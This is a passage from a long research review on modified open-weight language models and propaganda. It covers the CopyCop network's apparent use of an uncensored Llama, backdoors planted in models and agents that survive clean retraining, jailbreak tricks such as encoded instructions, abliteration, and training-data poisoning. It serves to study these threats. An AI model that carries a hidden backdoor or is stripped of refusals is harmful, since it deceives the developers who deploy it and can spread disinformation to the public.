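Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, passes on censorship less reliably than building on a Chinese model's weights, because the new model learns only from the answers in its training data. *R1dacted* (2025) tested six smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. The six models censored only 0.15–0.30% of 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors.

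But a few censored examples can be enough to pass on the behaviour. The researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and used them to fine-tune a Qwen model. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan (95.5%). Its scores in maths and science hardly changed.

A newer test also found no transfer. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT trained a model on financial reasoning data from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. The new model did not take on DeepSeek's censorship. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, for example, it said there was evidence for them, while DeepSeek's model denied it.

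CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* reports that DeepSeek's censorship did not carry over to a new model built on OpenAI's gpt-oss and trained on data that contained nothing politically sensitive about China. This is less surprising than it sounds, because earlier research suggests that a trait can pass through unrelated data when both models share the same starting weights, and DeepSeek and gpt-oss do not. The test is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a company fine-tunes a Chinese model directly.

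### Hidden behaviour that survives retraining

Someone can also deliberately plant a backdoor in a model before sharing it. The model then behaves normally until the input contains a particular pattern, which triggers the planted behaviour. In several experiments, backdoors have survived further training on clean data.

In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its hidden instructions, then fine-tuned the model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles by subject. The backdoor weakened but still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it.

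Retraining on more clean data doesn't always remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports a test in which compromised AI agents kept the planted behaviour after retraining on as many as 5,000 clean examples. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) that backdoors in coding agents can survive supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement training. An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to last longer.

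In these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, and none tested a hidden political slant. The experiments show what an attacker could do to developers who build on a shared model, but not how often such attacks happen. Albergotti writes that there has never been solid evidence of the backdoors that American officials fear in Chinese models.

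## Who has used modified models to mislead the public, and with what effect?

The best-documented case is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites that very likely uses an uncensored version of Meta's Llama to rewrite articles. An earlier website from the same operation used an ordinary OpenAI model for this task, and the modification seems to add fairly little by comparison. The operators put much of the slant into their instructions, and the stories that reached a large audience were fabrications planted among the rewritten news.

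### The CopyCop network

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shift public opinion. It mainly aims to weaken support for Ukraine. Insikt Group, the research division of the security company Recorded Future, counted at least 300 websites that CopyCop set up in the first nine months of 2025. Most of them pose as local news outlets in countries such as France, Germany and the United States. One cluster poses as a fact-checking organisation called Truefact and publishes in languages including Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

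According to Insikt Group, John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU reportedly helped pay for his AI servers.

Most of the material on the sites is real news that a language model has rewritten, which makes a site look like a working newspaper. The operators plant a much smaller number of invented stories among these articles, often with forged documents or deepfake videos, and friendly influencers spread these stories on social media. In March 2025, for example, one site claimed that President Zelensky was using American aid to pay journalists to criticise Donald Trump. It cited a document on Ukrainian presidential letterhead that was almost certainly forged.

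### How strong is the evidence for a modified model?

The strongest evidence is text that a language model left in published articles. A February 2025 article on a fake American news site contains an offer to rewrite the text using information from before the model's "knowledge cutoff of January 2023". A June 2025 story about a supposed Russian plan for a huge attack on Ukraine ends with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". These leftovers show that the operators used a language model to rewrite articles, but not which model they used or whether anyone had modified it.

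Dougan's own statements are the next best evidence. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. In an interview with French media that June, he said he didn't rely on commercial AI services. His word alone would not be enough, because he has an interest in sounding capable and the network has set up parody websites to mock its investigators.

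But other evidence supports part of his account. The French interview showed an on-screen script that restarts Ollama, the program for running models on one's own computer. In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan also hosted a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface often used with such models. He therefore very likely ran models himself. Whether they were uncensored is less certain, because Ollama runs ordinary models too. On this point, Insikt Group relies on Dougan's remarks and earlier Washington Post reporting.

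The weakest step in Insikt Group's argument is from Llama in general to specific models. It names two candidates, Orenguteng's *Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored* and *dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b*, because they were the most popular uncensored versions of a model whose knowledge cutoff, March 2023, was close to the date in the leaked text. However, models are often wrong about their own cutoff dates, and Dougan could have used a less popular version or made his own. Insikt Group also treats the base model as Llama 3.1, although both candidates are built on Llama 3. Dougan may have used one of them, but nobody has confirmed it.

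Dougan also said at the roundtable that he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles so he could fine-tune Western models on them. Insikt Group gives no evidence that TASS agreed or that he did the training. Training a model on TASS articles could give it a pro-Russian slant that appears without any instruction, whereas removing its refusals makes it comply with more requests.

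### The leaked instructions

Researchers in France (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) have since examined what the operators asked their model to do. For *Propaganda Forensics*, they collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's websites, from December 2024 to December 2025. They compared these with 2,385 articles from the same period by journalists at 12 mainstream French publications.

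Icard and colleagues used an AI model to search the fake sites' articles for leftover traces of the model that wrote them. It flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the collection, across 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained the writing model's comments on its task, 81 gave the writer an invented identity, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience, and 42 contained stray English. The counts are approximate because the researchers didn't check them against human judgements. One of their examples of stray English is an invitation to receive new posts by email, which the website's own software could have added.

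The most revealing leftover is a ten-point checklist at the end of an article about Jeffrey Epstein, in which the model wrote how it had followed each of its instructions. Three were ordinary rewriting tasks: extract the article, translate it into French and reword it without changing the substance. The model also had to leave out any mention of other media, condemn President Macron, condemn Zelensky and the Ukrainian military leadership, write positively about Putin, and focus on any problems in the French economy that the original mentioned. The last instruction was not to write about people the original did not mention.

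Instructions like these may explain some of the network's odder articles, such as one accusing Macron's government of worsening a critical economic situation by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

The full checklist appears in only one article, but fragments elsewhere suggest that the operators used similar instructions widely. One leftover note, for instance, points out that the original article didn't mention Macron. Icard and colleagues also looked for the effects that such instructions should have. If the model has to leave out other media, its articles should contain fewer quotations, which they measured as follows:

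quotation score = sentences containing a quotation ÷ all sentences

On average, 11% of the sentences in the fake sites' articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in mainstream articles. In a 14-sentence article, the median length on the fake sites, that is one or two sentences rather than four or five. The fake sites' articles were also more subjective and more negative, and nearly 10% of them shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the mainstream press.

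All of this fits the checklist, but it doesn't prove the checklist caused it. One collection is machine-written propaganda and the other is journalism written by people, so they would probably differ even without the checklist.

### Which model wrote the French articles?

Icard and colleagues also tested whether Llama had written the articles. Their method relies on the tendency of language models to change AI-written text less than human-written text when they rewrite it. They had seven small open-weight models rewrite articles from both collections, and measured how much of each article survived:

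similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

If it takes 800 edits to turn a 2,000-character article into a rewrite of the same length, the similarity is 1 − 800/2,000 = 0.6. A model that wrote the propaganda, or a closely related model, should have higher similarity scores on the propaganda than on the journalism.

Both of Insikt Group's uncensored candidates changed the journalism more than the propaganda, and so did the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B. But so did Mistral 7B, which showed the largest difference, and Zephyr, which is built on Mistral 7B. Alibaba's Qwen2 showed no clear difference, and Google's Gemma 2 changed the propaganda more.

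The result is evidence that the operators used a Llama model, and they may also have used one from Mistral. It can't show that the model was modified, because ordinary Llama passed the test along with the uncensored versions. It also doesn't rule out commercial models, because the test didn't include any.

### What did the prompt supply, and what did the model supply?

The checklist suggests that much of the slant came from the prompt. If Dougan had already trained a model to favour Russia, he would have had less need to tell it to praise Putin. This is only weak evidence against the TASS training, because an operator could use both methods, but it shows that the training isn't needed to explain the articles.

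Dougan runs an uncensored model on his own server. The modification makes the model unlikely to refuse requests, which matters when a program processes thousands of articles with little human checking. Running it on his own server also means that no AI company can read his instructions or close his account, but an unmodified copy of Llama there would give him the same protection.

Even the first advantage may be small for this kind of work. In 2023, DC Weekly, an earlier site from the same operation, rewrote news with a commercial model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-3 from a note left on the site. Other notes describe articles as critical of American support for the war in Ukraine, or as favourable to Republicans and Trump. The operators therefore got slanted articles from a commercial service before they had an uncensored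 model.

Insikt Group suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and that this led to more leftover model notes in the published articles. Some of these notes show that the model had trouble producing its answer in the required format. But similar notes from OpenAI's model appeared on DC Weekly, so careless checking could explain much of the problem.

Fine-tuning gave Yannic Kilcher's 4chan bots their slant, but they repeated the forum's opinions to people who mostly held them already, so the case offers little evidence about persuasion.

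### Did AI make the propaganda more effective?

DC Weekly offers the best evidence on this question because its operators switched to AI on a known date. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan American website The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, it used AI to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues compared the two periods using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

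After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. It also covered a wider range of subjects, probably because the operators no longer needed sources that already had the slant they wanted. They could have the model add it to an ordinary news story. Leftover text shows that they also used AI to score possible articles for importance, which may have saved time in choosing them. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the site in the same month, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

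The articles didn't become more persuasive after the switch. In a survey experiment, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine and rated their agreement with each article's main claim. The articles were drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the website equally credible before and after the switch.

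AI thus seems to have increased the quantity of propaganda without measurably changing its quality. This estimate is for a commercial model, since DC Weekly was using OpenAI's. No comparable study covers the network's later move to its own models. Participants were paid to read the articles, so the experiment can't show how many people would have come across them otherwise.

### How far did the stories travel?

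Many of CopyCop's sites seem to have had almost no audience. Of 35 American sites that Insikt Group found in April 2025, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media by that September. The other 29 had only republished news from elsewhere. Some may be reserves, because the operators register sites in batches and often leave them idle until they want to plant a story. Even so, using a model to fill these 29 sites has increased the supply of propaganda much more than its reach.

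A few of the operation's stories reached a large audience. DC Weekly helped to spread a false claim that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Insikt Group reports that CopyCop's stories regularly reach the third and fourth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, and that some have reached the fifth. The scale measures how far a story spreads, but not whether anyone believes it. Its categories range from a single online community, through several platforms and the mainstream press, to prominent public figures and finally a political response.

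The language model probably contributed only indirectly to these successes. Insikt Group thinks that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and sometimes Dougan himself, prepares the planted stories. The news that the model rewrites makes the website around them look genuine. This may have helped the yacht story spread, but nobody has tested whether it would have spread as well from a nearly empty site or from an influencer's account alone.

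The division of labour isn't strict, since the June 2025 story about a huge Russian attack was fabricated and also contained leftover text from a model. Insikt Group found that two other pro-Russian networks passed that story on, a much smaller success than the yacht story had.

Even if the network reached many people, that would not show that it changed many minds. More generally, DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but their effect on public opinion remains in question.

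### Operations that used ordinary chatbots

Other operations have had success with commercial chatbots that they could not modify. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI put the Russian operation in category five and the Iranian one in category four of a six-category scale. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the first operations the company had reported as high-impact.

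The Russian operation ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). They also used it to make fake leaked documents. But much of what the organisation published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). An uncensored model would have added little to this operation, because ordinary models don't refuse to write office reports and people did much of the other writing.

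The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. Here, too, the deception was largely about who wrote the articles, and a model can't detect that from a request for an article.

A third case shows that a campaign may need little AI for its main content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI reviewed were copied from elsewhere online. The campaign's overall reach was limited, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

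These operators lacked privacy. OpenAI could read the Russian group's reports to its superior, publish details of the operation and close the accounts. Losing the accounts may matter less than being observed, because an operator can open a new account or switch to another service but can't take back what the company has already seen. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had first exposed a year earlier and that had since resumed, using other companies' AI tools as well. Operators could avoid being observed this way by running any open-weight model privately, whether or not somebody had removed its refusals.

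The comparison is biased because OpenAI can find operations that use its own services, while a group that runs a model privately leaves traces only in what it publishes. CopyCop became known partly because its operators were careless and Dougan talked about his methods. More careful users of modified models may exist, so the small number of known cases doesn't show that such use is rare.

### Would an uncensored model help?

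Laboratory tests can show what a propagandist would gain from removing refusals. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from NATO's centre for strategic communications, tested eight models, including an abliterated one from a developer called Huihui AI. The scores give the share of prompts that led to an answer against the rules:

| Model | Misinformation | Other harmful content |
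|---|---|---|
| Huihui AI (abliterated) | 80% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% |

The abliterated model scored 44 points above the next model on other harmful content, such as help with weapons and crime. On misinformation, it scored only about 6 points above DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary model that anyone can download. Someone who wanted false news articles would therefore have gained little by switching to it from DeepSeek-R1, but a lot by switching from Claude.

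The figures don't measure the effect of abliteration, because Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia didn't test the unmodified version of the Huihui model. Many of their prompts also used tricks to get around refusals, such as encoded instructions. Across the test, direct requests worked 12% of the time, while the most effective trick worked 48% of the time. Users of an uncensored model may therefore not need to find a trick that works, an advantage the overall scores don't capture.

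The same report describes a seven-day campaign against a heart medicine in which AI-run accounts reached more than 85,000 people, and 347 genuine users repeated the campaign's claims. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't state whether the campaign ran on real platforms or in a simulation, so these figures may not show an effect on the public. They also don't state which models wrote the posts, so the campaign can't count as evidence about modified models.

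Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested political commentary instead of false claims. He assigned eight invented personas, with different politics and styles, to four ordinary models small enough to run on consumer hardware. The models then replied in character to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, so modifying the models to stop them refusing could not have made them more compliant with this task.

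The choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. When arguing against another user's comment, all four models produced extreme replies 94–97% of the time with an aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona, but only 37–67% of the time with an empathetic, analytical far-right one. One of the four, Qwen3-30B, scored all the replies, including its own, and Olejnik didn't measure whether they would persuade anyone. Still, a gap this large suggests that an operator can make replies much more or less extreme by rewriting a few lines of the persona's description.

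The two tests differ mainly in their prompts. Ordinary models often refuse to state something false, but they will usually argue for an opinion. Most of CopyCop's known instructions call for opinions, namely criticism of Macron and Zelensky and praise for Putin, rather than particular false claims. Removing refusals probably helps more with outright fabricated stories. CopyCop produces far fewer of these and seems to leave them largely to human writers.

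## How does the output of modified models affect the wider supply of information?

AI-written text now makes up a large and growing part of the web, and it can affect people who never visit the page where it first appeared. Chatbots and search engines may use it in their answers, and developers may train new models on it. It may also crowd out the little genuine reporting on small places and topics, or make people doubt real material. Researchers have partly measured each of these effects, but they have almost never established whether a modified model wrote the text.

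### How much of the web is AI-written?

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use as training data, and corrected for AI detectors' errors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

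Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, give a much lower figure for English-language pages (10% in July 2026) than Visokay and colleagues' 33% for pages only in English. Both teams used the same archive and had one detector in common. The gap is probably largely due to what each team counts, since Bestvater and colleagues include only pages with significant signs of AI writing. Their figure is over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release.

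The share is higher still among new articles, but it has stopped growing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a finding by the company Graphite that about half of new English-language articles have been mainly AI-written since early 2025. The AI-written share of all pages can still rise, because new articles add to an older stock that people wrote.

Most of this text is on pages that few people visit. About four-fifths of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured came from sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, that few important sites link to. According to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, an earlier Graphite study found that most AI-written articles don't appear in Google results or ChatGPT's answers.

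### What do chatbots retrieve?

Many chatbots search the web before answering and summarise the pages they find, so a new page can change an answer without any retraining. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote, collecting 128 answers from each. It reports that Claude repeated contested or false claims from such sites in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

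A model can repeat a claim without endorsing it. When Mistral repeated a claim, it stated the claim as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. Such answers made up about a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from an unqualified yes to saying there was no evidence. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation.

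GDI chose these subjects because mainstream outlets hardly cover them. Such a gap is called a data void, and a chatbot that searches for information there will find mostly the sites that made the claim. The 70% therefore can't be applied to questions in general. The overall rate would be:

overall rate = (share of questions in data voids × rate there) + (share of other questions × rate there)

The real share of questions about such subjects is unknown, but if it were one in 1,000, a 70% rate on those questions would add only 0.07 percentage points to the overall rate.

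The company NewsGuard reported that 33% of chatbot answers repeated claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower figures using different questions. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, of which 5% supported the claims and 8% cited the Pravda network. Almost all of these citations came from very specific prompts that matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard's figure included answers that flagged the claims as disinformation.

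The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation under EU sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, and another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctioned source. ISD, which studies disinformation, checked answers to 300 queries for Russian state-attributed content. It found such content in just over 10% of answers to neutral queries and almost a quarter of answers to queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views.

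| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDI | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% repeated a contested or false claim |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | Lurid claims by one fake organisation | 16.6% endorsed the claims or treated them as legitimate |
| ISD | Neutral and slanted queries in five languages | 18% included Russian state-attributed content |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, some of them widely debunked | 5% supported the claims |

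The results are not directly comparable, because citing a source, repeating its claim and endorsing the claim are different things. But they suggest that the amount of reliable coverage matters a lot. Alyukov and colleagues see this as evidence against "grooming", which means deliberately flooding the web to influence chatbots. But both explanations can be true, because someone who invents a story about a village that no other outlet covers is using a data void on purpose.

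None of these tests shows an effect of modified models. The answers came from companies' own models, and the false claims could have come from any source. The Volnoye claim, for example, was a defence ministry statement that Russian state media repeated, and it required no AI.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) come closer to measuring how AI-written text enters chatbots' answers. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 queries about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. The detector classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Pages written by AI aren't necessarily false, and the detector can't identify which models wrote them.

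The number of people who get news from AI chatbots is still fairly small. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and that 1% call AI their main source. Use is not rising in the UK and the US, according to Press Gazette. In the 27 countries where the survey asked about checking sources, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original. These figures exclude the AI summaries in search results, which people see without choosing to use a chatbot.

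### Small places and neglected topics

A few generated articles can make up much of what is available about a small town, but they would be a tiny share of the coverage of a national election. Visokay and colleagues cite a study of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, in which about 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets. Some of those articles may be accurate, and AI may help a small newsroom publish more local news.

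The studies above count AI text or test chatbots' answers, so they can't show whether generated text drives out genuine reporting. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same towns over time and record how many original reports each received before and after AI articles arrived.

Reliable coverage can also disappear from chatbots' answers while it remains online. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than sites with misinformation do, which could leave a chatbot with a data void.

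Blocking bad sources doesn't fill the gap either. In a small trial with Claude, GDI excluded 191 sites from the search results. Those sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the exclusions and in one with them. But the number of answers that agreed with the claims hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34). Although the sample is too small to rule out a benefit, the result suggests that the same claims were available elsewhere.

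### Propaganda in training data

Removing what a model has learned is harder than removing a bad website from search results, which a company can do in a day. In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined how much propaganda reaches training data. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline*, found that Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release of about 2 billion items, they would make up 0.002% of it. Slocum and colleagues used the same number of documents to implant one false claim in a model, but their documents all supported that claim, and the model was trained on them after its ordinary training.

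DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. Its researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could produce the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times.

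DFRLab found no such trace of other propaganda. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a long-running Russian operation called Doppelgänger, but the model reproduced none of the material DFRLab tried. Pages from a Chinese network called Glassbridge loaded their text in a way that Common Crawl couldn't read, so it stored empty pages. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda's articles properly because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended.

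DFRLab's results support the claim that some state propaganda got through Meta's filters, which is narrower than its conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". Even if a model can reproduce an article when given the first sentence, its answers may still contradict the article's claims when a user asks about them.

There is better evidence that such material can change a model's answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open training dataset for text that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which suggests the text had spread widely through copying.

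The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B additional pre-training on state-scripted articles. After it had trained on 6,400 of them, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Training on the scripted articles also changed the model's answer on whether China is an autocracy from yes to no. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese text, so the new articles probably had more influence than they would in a model trained on plenty of it.

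People presumably wrote most of this state media, but the experiment suggests that mass-produced text from a slanted model could have a similar effect if enough of it got past developers' filters. Some developers filter for political reasons. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's, so web text on some subjects presents only one viewpoint.

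### Model collapse

Generated text could make later models worse even if none of it is propaganda. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output undergo "model collapse", in which they lose information, starting with rare cases.

Suppose that a collection of 1,000 articles contains one about a particular village. A model learns the proportions exactly and writes 1,000 new articles, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about the village. The chance that none of them is about the village is:

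(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on the new articles, there is a 37% chance that the village disappears for good. After ten such rounds, the chance is about 84%. A subject that fills 100 of the 1,000 articles has almost no chance of disappearing.

The result changes if developers keep the original articles. If a model trains on both the old and new collections, at least one in 2,000 of its training articles will always be about the village. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that accumulating data this way prevents collapse rather than merely delaying it.

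*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines why this works. In a simple case, each model only has to estimate an average, and every round adds an equally large batch of data. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error (measured as variance), so the total grows without limit. If developers keep all the batches, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data and adds only a hundredth as much error as the first. The total then never exceeds:

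1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error is at most 64% higher than with the original data alone, however many rounds follow.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that models trained on a mix of real and generated data generally still get worse unless the generated share becomes vanishingly small. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications. Some include any loss of quality, while others include only a loss that keeps growing. They consider the catastrophic versions unlikely because developers keep their old data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also cites research showing that a high enough proportion of real data is critical.

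Web pages written before AI text became common will preserve older knowledge fairly well, but they can't cover newer subjects, such as a village that first appears in the news in 2026, when human and AI text are already mixed. Reliable provenance marks would help developers separate human text from AI text.

### Doubt about genuine material

People who know that AI can produce convincing fakes may also reject real material. A politician can exploit this by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-generated, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, argue that misinformation can serve to wear down shared standards of truth as well as to persuade people of a particular claim.

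Suspicion of AI can also affect honest writers. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues mention the case as a warning against treating a detector's score as proof.

The University of Oxford reports that trust in news has fallen to 37% across 48 countries and territories, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. The decline could have many causes, and the survey doesn't link it to AI-written text, let alone to modified models.

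### Does a larger supply matter?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown, because demand and attention limit how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already cheap to produce and easy to find before generative AI, but the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions consumed most. People would not have more time to read false stories if there were more of them. They also expect better-written misinformation to make little difference, since reliable news can improve too. By their estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

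Several later findings fit this argument. AI text has grown mostly on sites with few important links, many of CopyCop's sites had almost no audience, and eight weeks of hidden arguments from a chatbot barely changed people's views. Simon and colleagues also doubted that personalised messages would be much more persuasive. In the largest persuasion study, using personal information made little difference.

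Other findings count against this argument. In 2023, Simon and colleagues called the idea that AI makes content more persuasive unproven, but later experiments found that AI conversations persuade people better than human experts do. Chatbots can also expose people to propaganda they did not look for, because the answer to a neutral question may summarize a propaganda site. Simon and colleagues are right that text has no effect until a person sees it, but a page that nobody visits can now reach people through a chatbot's answer.

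Researchers also disagree about cause and effect. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, argue that polarisation and mistrust make misinformation appealing, rather than misinformation causing them. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that each can reinforce the other, so a study of direct effects alone would miss part of the harm.

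The sceptics seem mostly right about well-covered subjects, where thousands of extra articles will probably change little. Their case is weaker for data voids, subjects with so little coverage that a handful of pages can supply the whole answer. Their case also rests mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with fewer outlets probably have more data voids.

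### Which text came from a modified model?

Almost no studies distinguish text written by modified models from text written by ordinary ones. Detectors look for patterns that many models share, and tests of chatbots record which website an answer drew on, but not how the website produced its text. Icard and colleagues came closest with their test of French propaganda, but it could not distinguish uncensored versions of Llama from the ordinary one.

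Better detectors may still be unable to tell an uncensored model's articles from its parent's, because the two models share most of their weights and probably write routine news in much the same way. If their articles are the same, the modification matters only when the parent would have refused to write one. Researchers could measure how often that happens by giving both models a few hundred news stories, along with the instructions that CopyCop's operators accidentally published, and counting the refusals. For a model fine-tuned to have a political slant, they would compare the content of the articles instead.

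To measure how much text modified models produce, researchers need samples known to come from them, such as records from a seized server or files from a former operator. They could then test whether any method reliably distinguishes these samples from the parent model's output. Knowing when an operator switched from an ordinary model to a modified one would also help, because researchers could compare the website's output before and after, as Wack and colleagues did when DC Weekly first adopted AI.

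Measuring the effect on the public requires data that companies hold. Search engines and chatbot providers could report how often pages from a known operation appear in their answers and how many people see them. Researchers could then show some participants answers that draw on those pages, show others answers that don't, and compare what the two groups believe afterwards. Alyukov and colleagues ask AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots. Such data could also show how often people ask about a place like Volnoye.

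## Can safeguards survive modification, and can its side effects be detected?

Developers can make some hazardous knowledge hard to restore by keeping it out of a model's training data, but nobody has yet built refusals that reliably survive deliberate retraining. Side effects are easier to deal with, because a downstream developer can usually detect a rise of a few percentage points in the error rate by asking the original and modified models the same thousand questions. Tracing a modified model is harder, partly because people who run an open-weight model can switch off the most common kind of watermark.

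### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals is dangerous because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could be kept from learning that knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. To test for this knowledge safely, they asked the models about fairly harmless facts that tend to accompany it.

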